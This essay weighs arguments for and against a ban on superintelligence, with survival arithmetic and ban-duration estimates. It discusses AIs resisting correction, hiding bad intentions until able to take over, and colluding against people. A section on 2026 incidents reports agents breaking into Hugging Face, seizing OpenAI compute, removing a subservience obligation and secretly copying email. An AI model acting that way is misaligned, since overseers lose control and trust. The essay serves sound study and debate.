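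People can make good use of something they do not understand, as the comparison with Windows shows. A security hole in Windows is dangerous only when somebody goes looking for it, and Windows does not do that itself. Not understanding a system is a much bigger problem if the system might work against its makers.

### What training leaves open

Bensinger and colleagues say that an AI has a goal if it persistently steers events towards some outcome, whether or not it has feelings or desires. The chess program Stockfish has a goal in this sense, and it takes its opponent's pieces because that helps it win. They argue that developers will build AIs with goals on purpose, because finishing a long project requires adapting to setbacks and carrying on. Whatever the goal is, an AI is less likely to reach it if somebody switches the AI off or changes its goal, and more likely to reach it with more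 resources. A capable AI with the wrong goal would therefore have a reason to resist correction.

An AI could end up with the wrong goal because training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Soares compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving children, and a taste for sugar and fat helped them do so while such food was scarce. Once people could make as much of it as they liked, the same taste made them ill. They also invented birth control. An observer of early humans would have seen that they reproduced very successfully, but could not have told whether they cared about reproduction itself or about things that led to it.

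Soares concludes that the good behaviour of today's AIs is no evidence either way about whether developers are instilling the right goals, because people would see the same behaviour if developers were instilling odd goals that happened to overlap with the right ones during training. He thinks the exceptions are more informative, such as chatbots that encouraged users' delusions. When asked in the abstract, these systems correctly answered that someone with symptoms of psychosis should get some sleep, but they behaved differently in real conversations.

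This goes a little too far, because if strange failures are evidence for odd goals, then fewer strange failures must be at least slight evidence against them. The exception is an AI that behaves well to avoid detection, which would also produce few visible failures.

The evolutionary comparison also has a weakness, because developers can inspect an AI system and change its training in response to any fault they notice, while natural selection had no comparable way to correct early humans' sweet tooth.

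In the 2026 essay *Against Doom & Pause AI*, SE Gyges considers it major progress that people can now convey their intentions and preferences to a computer, which was impossible ten years earlier. This is good news, because early writers on AI risk worried about machines that would take instructions too literally. But Bensinger and colleagues distinguish between knowing what people value and acting on it. An AI can pass an ethics test without having the values it describes, just as a fraudster can know the law and still break it.

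Bensinger and colleagues also need to show that a wrong goal would be fatal rather than just annoying. They argue that a superintelligence would put the planet to other uses with as little concern for people as builders have for the weeds on a construction site. Some economists' reasoning suggests that it would keep people around to trade with, because even a stronger party can gain from trade with a weaker one. They reply that this fails once the stronger party gains more by taking what the weaker one has. People did not keep trading with horses after cars replaced them. The reply is sound if the AI is powerful enough to take what it wants and has no reason of its own to spare people.

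### Before and after

Even if developers cannot read an AI's goals and often give it slightly wrong ones, they could still test it, find the faults and retrain it, as they do today. The case for a ban therefore depends above all on the third step, the claim that safety methods tested on AIs too weak to overpower humanity may fail on AIs strong enough to do so. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call this the fundamental difficulty.

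They ask the reader to imagine making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. He could first serve as mock dictator of a town, to see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople could still beat him up and refuse him the job, so the trial would be little guide to what he would do with an army. Researchers could try to fool an AI into believing that it has a chance to seize power, but an AI that falls for this is less capable than the one they are worried about. They could also try to read the AI's thoughts, but they would need a theory of how its thinking changes as it becomes more capable, and they could not safely test that theory on an AI that could actually seize power.

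Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* uses historical examples from space travel. NASA built its Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio, so that engineers could fix problems after it reached Mars. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could then no longer receive an update to correct the mistake.

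NASA lost contact with another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked during eleven months in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant laws of physics, had experience with earlier probes, and understood its spacecraft far better than anyone understands the inside of a language model.

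These cases show that careful people can miss something important, but they don't show how often. Barak complains that the book discusses reactors and spacecraft that had accidents but never the many that worked. Viking 1 itself worked on Mars for six years before it failed. Yudkowsky would answer that space probes succeed because engineers begin with a design that ought to work for well-understood reasons. If someone asked the same engineers for a contagious virus that makes people immortal, they would refuse, because nobody has a good enough theory of what such a virus would be like. He thinks engineers should refuse a request for a safe superintelligence for the same reason.

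A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that the real dispute is about how much of what people learn from weaker AIs will carry over to stronger ones, and that the essay does not settle this. That seems right. Yudkowsky does not claim that nothing will carry over, and most of his opponents accept that some version of the first critical try exists.

### Learning from a gradual rise

Barak thinks capability will keep rising continuously, with different skills passing the human level at different times, so there will be no sharp line between before and after. In his version of the story, many generations of Bobs do an intern's work, then a manager's, and perhaps one becomes mayor of a real town. To take everyone by surprise, they would all have to hide their intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else, which Barak finds very unlikely. He expects people to see failures of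 increasing size, but concedes that they might explain the failures away, in which case humanity would have had many shots and "missed them all".

Yudkowsky replied in the discussion that there is still a gap between failures people can learn from and failures that kill them, however slowly they cross it. He has since compared the problem to the one France faced in 1940. France had spent years building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its borders, and had learned all it could from the previous war. The German army took time to reach Paris, but it came through the Ardennes forest faster than the French had thought possible, and France had no chance to rebuild its forts using what it had learned from the attack.

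Gradual progress can make the last step smaller, though it does not remove it. An engineer who has loaded a bridge with 90 tonnes knows a good deal about how it will respond to 100. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that an AI, unlike a bridge, might choose to behave well only until it is strong enough to get away with behaving badly.

Another commenter on Barak's review made this worry more precise. Suppose AIs above capability level *X* can reliably hide bad intentions, and AIs above level *Y* can take over. If *Y* is far above *X*, researchers can catch and study only the AIs below *X*, but their methods have to work all the way up to *Y*. If *Y* is below *X*, some AIs will be able to do great damage before they can reliably hide their plans, which is dangerous but gives people a chance to notice. Nobody knows where *X* and *Y* lie. Barak replies that the tendency to scheme would itself develop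 gradually, so researchers would see it in models too clumsy to hide it.

Bensinger and colleagues wrote that once AI can do something at all, it vastly outperforms people at it immediately or very soon afterwards. When a critic in the comments asked for evidence, a defender of the essay conceded that the sentence was hyperbolic. The defender estimated that Go programs took about eight years to go from competent play to far surpassing every human, and that chess programs took about forty.

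The critic argued that if AIs stay near the human level for several years, people could study them, use them for research, and recognise that something serious was happening. The critic thought a three-year window would make a takeover about a third as likely. Even so, the critic put the chance of a takeover at around 35%. That estimate conflicts with MIRI's confidence and its policy advice, but it is still worrying.

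Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would use the time well. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, another of the book's supplements, they argue that a warning is useless to people who do not know how to act on it. In *Will there be warning shots?* they add that people get used to warnings, so an AI that tries a little harder to escape than the last one did will not be treated as news.

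### Aligned AIs, and AIs that help

If developers could align a superintelligence, they would not need to contain it, and the proofs about containment would not matter much. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (January 2025), Barak proposes aligning AIs by having them follow a detailed specification, much like a body of law, and fill any gaps as ordinary reasonable people would. He rejects the aim of making AIs love humanity and work out the right action from there. An AI that followed its specification would never defy its orders, even to save the world. Barak accepts this so that people keep the power to write and change the rules.

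An AI that follows rules would be easier to correct than one that acts on its own view of what is good. Barak admits that nobody yet knows how to make an AI comply as reliably as high stakes require. The AI must also keep complying once it is powerful enough to break the rules. In tests, an AI that complies only because it is too weak to do otherwise looks much the same as one that would continue to comply after gaining that power.

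One proposal is to have AI do the missing research. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on aligning superintelligence. Bensinger and colleagues recount that the company disbanded it ten months later, amid resignations and complaints that it was neglecting safety. Barak expects AI to help safety researchers greatly, but he rejects the plan of first building an expert AI scientist and letting it solve alignment before anyone deploys powerful systems. He thinks companies would already be using powerful AI widely by the time such a scientist existed, and that safety requires many layers of defence rather than one brilliant idea.

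He proposes always reserving a large enough share of computing power for safety work, which would stop progress in capability from crowding it out. This would be enough only if the safety problems grew no faster than the resources for solving them.

Barak summarises the book as arguing that an AI is either too weak to help much or already too dangerous to trust. The critics of *The Problem* think an AI could fall between the two. A defender of MIRI's position called hopeful stories of this kind "totally wild", saying it was hard to see how they would come about. One commenter replied that there was about a 60% chance that AIs would not start scheming until somewhat after they surpassed top human experts at nearly everything. People could then hand alignment research over to them in time. This estimate is a guess about the same unknown levels *X* and *Y*.

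Barak also argues that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence. He compares it to North Korea, whose weapons might have let it rule the world two hundred years ago. Today it is poor and isolated because other countries are stronger. In his view, aligned superintelligences can defend everyone else as long as they command far more resources than unaligned ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares respond that a plan for superintelligences to police one another would itself have to work the first time. Yudkowsky adds that if none of them cared about people, they could do better by making a deal with one another that excluded people. Barak's argument is a good answer to the fear that a single misaligned system would be fatal, but it holds only if developers have aligned most of the others, so it can't reassure anyone who doubts that they can align even one. Copies of one model might also share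 a hidden fault.

### An ordinary engineering risk?

Gyges regards AI as roughly a normal science, dangerous in the way that physics and biology are, though perhaps more so. Gyges therefore thinks people should manage its risks as they manage other risks, through safety evaluations, conditions for release and research into how models work. Gyges grants that, unlike those sciences, AI has nothing equivalent to uranium or smallpox samples to lock away.

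Barak is an optimist, but he thinks AI safety is harder than aviation safety. Modern airlines have about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. Airlines took fifty years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled about a hundredfold, even though everyone agreed on what counted as a safe landing. AI developers do not have fifty years, and an AI can go wrong in as many ways as people can use intelligence. The aviation industry also survived each crash and could investigate it. Yudkowsky complains that AI companies fall short of normal engineering, since a normal engineer would not risk everyone's life on a design nobody understands.

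Gyges argues that the old fear of a program in somebody's basement improving itself overnight is no longer convincing. Modern AI needs far more electricity and computing power than a basement can supply, and Gyges counts about five companies at the frontier, which leaves about five places to watch. Having so few is a real improvement, but the argument in *The Problem* applies equally to a system in a large data centre. Gyges also admits that more efficient computers or algorithms would weaken the point.

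The essay's most serious charge, that the pessimists never state what would prove them wrong, is largely but not entirely fair. When Barak asked what evidence from current AIs would change people's expectations, one commenter asked for either models that almost never fail at safety tasks within their abilities (for example, by lying in their written reasoning or deleting whole codebases) or a full human explanation of GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model by modern standards. Either would substantially shift that person's expectations, though probably not their overall view. Yudkowsky and Soares have a principled reason for being hard to persuade, since their theory gives little weight to good results from weak systems. They should therefore tell their critics what evidence would carry weight.

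### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of some of its *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that they ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of one, exposed some private data and copied private test data into a public dataset. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research prototype. OpenAI said customer data and services were unaffected. It noticed unusual activity only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

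Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI called the agents' actions an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test. Stuart Russell told a conference in November that the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. He called this a significant loss of control and warned that something similar could easily happen in financial markets.

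The incident fits Soares's account of training well, because the agents pursued success in a test in ways nobody had asked for. It also fits Barak's prediction that people would see harmful failures well before a fatal one. The break-in came to light, the companies investigated, and Hugging Face survived. The incident is strong evidence against the view that developers already reliably control their most capable systems. It does much less to settle the dispute between Soares and Barak, because both expected failures of this kind.

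In August, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reported another case, in which agents running on both companies' models had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, including one that involved removing an "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Later that month, *Scoop* (Mills 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many tasks the agents had performed and how serious each incident was.

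A smaller case is more informative about training. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training meant to make its models resist manipulation by hidden instructions. If so, a safety measure caused a fault that its designers had not foreseen. The case also slightly supports Barak's view, because people found the fault before it did any harm.

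Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. That would be a catastrophe in the ordinary sense, and also the kind of intermediate failure that Barak expects people to survive and learn from.

The companies have responded to the warnings. OpenAI published its September disclosures under a new framework for reporting such incidents, and Amodei called for slower development and stronger safeguards. This is a stronger response than Yudkowsky and Soares predicted, but it falls short of what they ask for, since a company can report a failure promptly without knowing how to prevent the next one.

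There have also been false alarms. When Microsoft, an airline, a bank and the American aviation regulator suffered disruptions in November, the US homeland security secretary repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. Investigators instead pointed to technical problems, including a router installation and a software bug.

### What weaker systems can show

Failures in today's AIs are stronger evidence about safety than successes are. Suppose a safe AI passes a certain test 99% of the time, and an AI that hides bad intentions passes it 95% of the time. If we start out thinking the two are equally likely, a failed test lowers the probability that the AI is safe from 50% to about 17%, while a pass raises it only to 51%. A hundred independent passes would raise it to 98%. But if the hiding AI passes as often as the safe one, the probability stays at 50% however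 many tests the AI passes.

Current systems can therefore show that a safety method is not good enough. If agents break out of a test today, their developers need something better before they build stronger agents. Researchers can also use current systems to see whether a method gets better or worse as models grow. To test whether lessons carry over, they can use one generation to predict how the next will behave, then check the predictions. A long run of correct predictions would support Barak, while a run of surprises, even harmless ones, would support Yudkowsky.

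The last prediction in such a series would still differ from the others, because it would concern an AI that could take over if it tried. No earlier test includes that opportunity, so good evidence from weaker systems can make a bad outcome less likely but cannot rule it out.

Evidence from current models is also most useful if a superintelligence is a larger version of them. Barak assumes it will be, to a significant extent. If building one requires completely different methods, he thinks people should expect it to take longer and worry less about current development. The safety lessons from today's models might then be of little use for whatever replaced them.

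## What unlimited time does and does not show

According to premise 3, any chance of losing control that remains after testing becomes a certainty given enough time. Yampolskiy relies on this when he insists on a permanent ban, because he thinks a safety measure that works for a century would still fail eventually. The premise is a mathematical claim, and whether it holds depends on how the risk changes from year to year.

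### The arithmetic of survival

Write *h*₁ for the hazard rate in the first year, *h*₂ for the rate in the second, and so on. The chance of getting through the first year is 1 − *h*₁. A world that has done so gets through the second year with probability 1 − *h*₂, so its chance of getting through both is (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂). The chance of getting through *n* years is

S(*n*) = (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₙ).

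At a constant risk of 1% a year, the chance of survival drops below half after 69 years. At one in a million a year, that takes about 690,000 years, more than twice as long as humans have existed.

The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice* (2020) about threats to humanity's survival, reverses this calculation, using how long people have survived to estimate the risk. In AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), he argues that natural disasters cannot carry a 1% risk of extinction per century, because people have already survived about 2,000 centuries. At that level of risk, the chance of surviving so long would be about two in a billion. Ord puts the natural risk at roughly one in 10,000 per century. Nobody can estimate the risk from superintelligence this way, because people have no record of living with it.

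### When the risk falls

If the yearly hazard falls over time, the chance of surviving forever depends on how fast it falls. If no single year is certain to be fatal, that chance is above zero if and only if the yearly hazards add up to a finite number.

The proof uses the fact that 1 − *h* is never more than e⁻ʰ for any hazard *h*, where e is about 2.718. The chance of survival is therefore at most e raised to minus the sum of the hazards, so if that sum grows without limit, the chance shrinks to zero. If the sum is finite, the hazards after some year add up to less than a half. The chance of a catastrophe after that year cannot exceed their sum, so a world that reaches that year has at least an even chance of lasting forever. Only a finite number of years come before then, and each is survivable, so the overall chance of lasting forever is above zero.

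Suppose the hazard starts at 1% and falls by 5% of its value each year, to 0.95%, then 0.9025%, and so on. These hazards add up to 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, and the chance of surviving forever is about 82%.

Catastrophe can be certain over unlimited time even if the annual risk falls towards zero. Suppose the risk in year *t* is 1/(*t* + 1), so it starts at a half, then drops to a third and a quarter. The chance of surviving *n* years is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ and so on, which cancels down to 1/(*n* + 1). That also falls towards zero, so catastrophe is eventually certain. Using 1/(*t* + 100) instead starts the risk at about 1% and makes the comparison with the other cases fairer.

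| Hazard in year *t* | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 36.6% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 1/(*t* + 100) | 50% | 9% | 0 |
| 1%, falling by 5% a year | 82% | 82% | 82% |

Ord gives an example of the third kind, which *What is existential security* reproduces. If the risk is 1% this century and falls by a tenth each century after that, humanity has a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. He calls this living within a "risk budget" for the whole future. He thinks staying within the budget could be easier than it sounds, since good institutions and a better understanding of the dangers would lower the risk in many later centuries at once. People may also run out of dangerous new technologies to invent.

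So premise 3 is false as stated, since a chance of failure can persist every year without adding up to a certainty. It would be true if "persists" meant that the yearly chance stays above some fixed minimum greater than zero, but then the argument's proponents would have to show that it does.

Surviving forever is also a poor standard for choosing between plans. Suppose that under plan A the yearly hazard starts at 1% and falls by 0.1% of its value each year. The hazards add up to 10 over all future years, which gives humanity about a 0.004% chance of lasting forever. Under plan B the hazard stays at one in a million every year, so the plan is certain to fail eventually. Yet plan B gives a 99.9% chance of surviving the next thousand years, compared with about 0.2% for plan A, and its survival odds stay higher for about ten million years. Someone who considered only the chance of surviving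 forever would still choose plan A.

Humanity may not have infinite time anyway. *What is existential security* considers a future that ends in a trillion years, when the last stars die. Over that period, a constant risk of one in 100 trillion a year would add up to only about 1%.

### Perpetual motion and perpetual safety

Yampolskiy thinks the hazard will not fall to a safe level and stay there. He compares lasting safety to perpetual motion. Every real machine, however well designed, loses energy to its surroundings and must stop without a fresh supply. To make the comparison hold, he would have to show that something prevents lasting safety by keeping the yearly hazard from shrinking fast enough.

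He points to the AI's growing abilities and its misuse by people, and adds that defenders have to protect everything because an attacker needs only one weakness. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that defenders can keep up for a while, but the gap in intelligence eventually becomes too big.

These are good reasons to expect the hazard to rise as AI becomes more capable, but weaker reasons to expect it to stay high forever. No known law sets a minimum rate of safety failures the way physics rules out a machine that loses no energy. Attackers keep coming, but defenders' tools also improve, and which side gains depends on the technology.

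The comparison with perpetual motion also leaves out maintenance. A clock is not a perpetual motion machine, but it keeps going as long as somebody winds it. People can likewise maintain a safety measure, and replace it when it wears out, if they survive its failures. Yampolskiy denies that they would survive, since an existential catastrophe allows no second chance. That makes a failure much worse, but it does not show how often failures happen.

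Yampolskiy sets the standard too high when he asks for software with "zero bugs for a hundred years or more", because most bugs in most programs kill nobody. When Fridman made this objection, Yampolskiy replied that a system can do damage in proportion to its capability, so a failure in one that can affect all of humanity could harm all of humanity. That is possible, but the hazard rate includes only the failures that actually cause such harm.

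People often quote Yampolskiy as putting the chance of extinction above 99%. On The Great Simplification, he explained that the figure expresses his view that control is impossible, just as he would give a perpetual motion machine odds of zero, rather than a forecast in which each extra nine means something. He added that without control it is only "a question of time" before the AI decides to do something with people. This second claim doesn't follow from the first. An AI that people cannot control might have stable goals, and if those goals leave room for people in its first century, they may still do so in its fiftieth. The AI is certain to turn against people eventually only if each year adds a new chance that it will, and if those chances don't shrink too quickly.

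### Machines that keep changing

In *Designing for perpetual control*, Remmelt Ellen tries to supply the missing reason. Ellen imagines a machine that runs without human help and keeps modifying itself in response to what it encounters. If only a tiny fraction of the possible series of modifications are safe for people, Ellen suggests, the machine will eventually follow an unsafe one. Unlike a perpetual motion machine, which would stop because it loses energy, this perpetual learning machine would keep running but gradually become less likely to run as its makers intended.

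Even if only a small fraction of paths are safe, the machine will not necessarily leave them. Almost every way of turning a steering wheel on a mountain road leads off the road, but drivers stay on it by watching the road and correcting their course. Engineers similarly protect stored data by keeping extra copies and comparing them. If each year's added protection cut the chance of an uncorrected error by a fixed proportion, the yearly chances would add up to a finite total, even over unlimited time. But protecting the code is easier than keeping its effects safe, because the same code can have very different effects once the machine has spread into new places or started to run new factories.

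Ellen's stronger argument is that the changes would not be random. Among machines that build and repair other machines, the parts and programs that cause more copies of themselves to exist will become more common, whatever anyone intended. Machines also need different surroundings from people, and tolerate temperatures and pressures that would kill us. Ellen argues that, over time, they would reshape the environment to meet those needs. People would have nothing to offer in exchange, because machines would do physical and intellectual work better. If this is right, the pressure against people continues as long as the machines do, and the hazard may rise.

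A commenter on the post objected that humanity is also a perpetual learning machine, so the same reasoning should count against it. The commenter added that more intelligence brings greater dangers but also greater ability to deal with them. Ellen answers that people share the basic needs of other living things, so if they poison their surroundings, they die too. This gives them a reason to stop that machines would lack.

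The commenter also suggested that people could keep their place if AIs supported rights for every individual, however weak. An AI that expects to exist for a long time has a reason to do so, because it cannot know whether it will always be among the strongest, and these rights could include human rights. The commenter admitted that this works only if long-lived individuals hold much of the power, and nobody knows whether they will. Ellen thought the machines would learn to look after their own needs long before they came to care about ours, and that people would be dead by then. Another of the commenter's ideas was for people to merge with AI, which Ellen called unstable because the human parts would perform worse and competition would remove them.

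The strength of Ellen's argument depends largely on competition. The argument is serious if many machines reproduce freely and nobody can stop the ones that spread fastest. But if one well-designed AI, or a group of them acting together, controls which machines are built, it can prevent the selection that Ellen describes. Such an AI would itself have to avoid drifting, so the problem remains, but it may be easier to manage in one place.

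Ellen does not need infinite time. The perpetual learning machine is an idealisation, like a frictionless engine, and the outcome Ellen fears in practice would take hundreds of years. That claim is better than one about eternity, but it needs an estimate of how fast the selection would work, which the comparison with perpetual motion cannot provide.

### One step or many?

Bostrom offers a reason to think the hazard would fall. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguished between *state risks*, which last as long as the world stays in some condition, and *step risks*, which come from moving to a new one. The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* illustrates the first kind with asteroids. If nobody learns to deflect them, a large one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is more time for it to happen. A step risk, like the risk of a surgical operation, arises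 during the change, and its total does not generally depend on how long the change takes. The entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

Suppose that creating superintelligence carries a one-time 10% risk of extinction, and that after a safe start the risk is one in a million per year. The chance of surviving 1,000 years is then about 90%. Wrongly applying the first year's 10% risk to every year would put that chance at about 10⁻⁴⁶.

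*Extinction risk and longtermism* takes this view in a reply to another philosopher, David Thorstad. It also quotes the economist Talbot Page, who wrote that for some suspected catastrophes "there is only one 'trial'", because the theory behind them is either true or false. For instance, if superintelligence is impossible to build, waiting another thousand years does not give the world a thousand more chances to build it.

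Yampolskiy can reply that AI will not stop at one step. He told Fridman that developers may keep each of the next few models safe, but that the models keep improving. If every new generation of superintelligence carries a 1% risk, people have only a 36.6% chance of getting through a hundred generations. A rival could also build a second superintelligence long after the first had proved safe. *Extinction risk and longtermism* concedes that some risk may remain unless a benign superintelligence gains a permanent advantage over all competitors.

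So the idea of a step risk works only if the steps end or become safer quickly enough. They might end because intelligence reaches a physical limit, or because the first superintelligence prevents anyone from building dangerous rivals, though neither is certain. Each generation might also help make the next one safer, so a hundred generations would not carry a hundred equal risks.

### The time of perils

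Ord and Thorstad disagree about the same question applied to all existential risks together. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. He hopes that humanity is passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a *time of perils*, in which technology has grown faster than wisdom, and that it will be much safer if it survives.

Thorstad examines this hope in *High risk, low reward* (2023). If the risk in every century is *r*, humanity can expect (1 − *r*)/*r* further centuries, which is four if *r* is 20% and 999 if it is 0.1%. Thorstad then calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. If the risk otherwise stays at 20% forever, the cut is worth only a tenth of a century of human life. If the risk stays at 20% for two centuries and then drops to 0.1% per century, the cut is worth 16 centuries. But if the dangerous period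 lasts twenty centuries, the cut is worth only 0.4 centuries, because humanity would probably not survive to reach the safe period.

Even if the risk is high today, preventing a catastrophe is therefore enormously valuable only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown this. People who think the risk is high usually blame new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still.

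Thorstad thinks Ord's hope that humanity will become wiser is too vague. He argues that even if all nations united, they would have at most about twenty times as much reason to reduce the risk as the largest countries have today, since each of those already contains at least 5% of the world's people. That is far less than the improvement Ord needs.

He takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, extra consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their wealth on safety. Aschenbrenner proved that under certain conditions the best use of resources would drive existential risk towards zero exponentially. The hazards would then add up to a finite sum, as in the 82% example.

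Thorstad's main doubt is that Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of the risk, while people who worry about AI blame technology, which safety spending also produces. Research on deflecting asteroids, for example, could help somebody steer one towards the Earth. He also points out that countries seldom spend the best amount on safety, because each would prefer the others to pay. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* still thought it natural that richer and smarter people would put more effort into staying alive, and added that a risk of one in 10,000, which Thorstad counts as low, is not really small if it recurs every century.

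Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the time of perils, for instance by putting the world under a single power able to manage the other risks. Supporters of building superintelligence would give this possibility a lot of weight. Opponents can answer that it assumes superintelligence can be controlled, which is the point in dispute.

Thorstad's doubts give some support to premise 3, since they make it less likely that risk will fall by itself. But they also make it harder to argue from that premise to a ban. If something else will probably destroy humanity within a few centuries, a ban on superintelligence saves only those centuries, not the billions of years that people often say are at stake.

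### Using the same number every year

Multiplying the yearly chances of avoiding a catastrophe gives the right chance of avoiding one over the whole period, however closely the years are connected, because each year's hazard is the chance of a catastrophe *given that none has happened yet*. The mistake is to estimate the hazard for the first year and use the same number for all the others.

Suppose a new AI is equally likely to be sound, with no risk, or flawed, with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The hazard in the first year is 1%. The chance of surviving 1,000 years is 50%, because a sound AI never fails. If the hazard stayed at 1%, that chance would be only 0.004%. The hazard falls even if nobody improves anything, because each safe year makes it less likely that the AI is flawed. After a hundred safe years, the chance that it is flawed drops from 50% to about 12%, and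 the hazard to about 0.23%.

Uncertainty about a constant rate has a similar effect. As *Extinction risk and longtermism* recounts, the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year. At that rate, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting another 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the figure at least ten times too high. Suppose Ng's rate is 0.01% and the two estimates are equally likely to be right. Humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years is then the average of the chances under each rate, or about 18%. Averaging the rates themselves, to get 0.055%, would wrongly give a 0.4% chance. Nearly all of the 18% comes from the possibility that Ng is right, so the chance of surviving into the distant future depends mostly on the lower estimate.

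These examples assume that a dangerous AI would show its fault at random times. Yudkowsky and Soares fear instead an AI that behaves well only until it is strong enough to win. The hazard from such an AI could stay near zero for decades and then suddenly jump. Yampolskiy raised this fear after the Hugging Face break-in, asking what else the agents had done that nobody had noticed.

Optimists can make mistakes about independence too. Suppose an AI has three safeguards, each of which fails 1% of the time. All three will fail together only once in a million times if their failures are unrelated, but they may fail together 1% of the time if they all rely on the same mistaken belief about how the AI works.

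### How long would a ban last?

The assumption of unlimited time counts just as much against bans. If a ban has a 2% chance of failing each year, because a government withdraws or somebody secretly builds a superintelligence, it will last 50 years on average. It has a 36% chance of lasting 50 years, a 13% chance of lasting 100, and no chance of lasting forever.

The risk could fall as countries get used to the ban, but it could also grow. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it can't, because with enough time researchers would probably find much more efficient ways to build AI, or some rogue group would get around the rules. If the yearly risk starts at 1% and grows by 5% of its value each year, the ban has only about a 12% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 61% if the risk stays at 1%.

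Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that a ban would not be hard to keep, because "not doing things is very easy". That is true of one person, but a permanent ban requires everybody to refrain, in every country and every generation. He saw the difficulty himself when discussing Americans who oppose new data centres, saying that plenty of other places would be happy to have them.

A ban has one advantage over a safety measure, which is that people would usually survive if the ban failed. Governments might discover an illegal project in time to stop it, and then repair the ban. But if somebody builds a superintelligence and premise 2 is true, the world is back in the situation that the ban was supposed to prevent. Yampolskiy complains that keeping an AI in a sealed environment only "buys you time", but the same is true of a ban unless it can last forever.

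The infinite limit therefore cannot show that a ban is better than safety measures. If the yearly risk of failure is constant, neither has any chance of lasting forever, so the choice has to depend on what happens over periods that people care about. As an invented example, suppose developers could build a superintelligence now, with controls that leave a constant 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year. The alternative is a ban with a 2% chance of failing each year, after which somebody less careful builds a superintelligence with a 1% chance of catastrophe each year.

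Over 50 years, the ban gives an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 78% for building now. Building now becomes the safer option after a little less than a century, and over 500 years it gives an 8% chance, compared with about 1% for the ban. Someone would therefore choose the ban if they mainly want to protect people alive today, but not if they think in terms of centuries.

The result changes again if people use the delay well. Suppose safety research during the ban ensures that whoever builds a superintelligence afterwards faces a hazard of only 0.1% a year, and suppose, generously, that this research takes effect from the start. The ban then gives a 98% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 50 years and 64% over 500. This fits Bostrom's distinction, which implies that there is no general reason to hurry or postpone a risky step, but that postponing makes sense if people can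 prepare for it and other dangers do not grow too much in the meantime.

Yudkowsky and Soares want the ban to last some decades. They want to use that time to make some people much more intelligent through biotechnology, so that future researchers would have a chance of getting superintelligence right on the first try. They would not want monitoring to last forever even if it could, because they think that would probably require harsh control over what people think and do, and they want humanity's descendants to be free to explore the stars.

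The more intelligent researchers their plan would produce could also find faster ways to build dangerous AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a partial understanding of today's models would make AI more efficient well before anyone could align it. The plan would also take time, since children born with greater intelligence would need two or three decades to become researchers. If it took forty years in all, a ban with a 2% yearly risk of failure would have a 45% chance of lasting long enough, and a ban with a 0.5% yearly risk would have an 82% chance.

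## How a small chance of extinction should count

People who reject the argument from unlimited time can still think it reckless to build a superintelligence that has, say, a 5% chance of causing extinction, even if nobody ever runs that risk again. This is premise 4, that even a small chance of extinction outweighs the benefits because the loss would be total. Advocates of a ban reach this conclusion using several rules for judging a *tail risk*, an unlikely outcome that would do very great harm. The rules differ on how small a chance of extinction would have to be to be acceptable.

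### Expected value and future generations

By expected value, the highest acceptable chance of catastrophe is *B*/(*B* + *L*), where *B* is the benefit if things go well and *L* is the loss if they don't. If only people alive today count, *L* is about eight billion lives. Many philosophers also count everyone who could have lived later. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, which disputes this view, traces it to Bostrom's 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste". In 2013 Bostrom wrote that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. That follows if 10¹⁶ people could live in the future, since a millionth of a percentage point of 10¹⁶ is 100 million.

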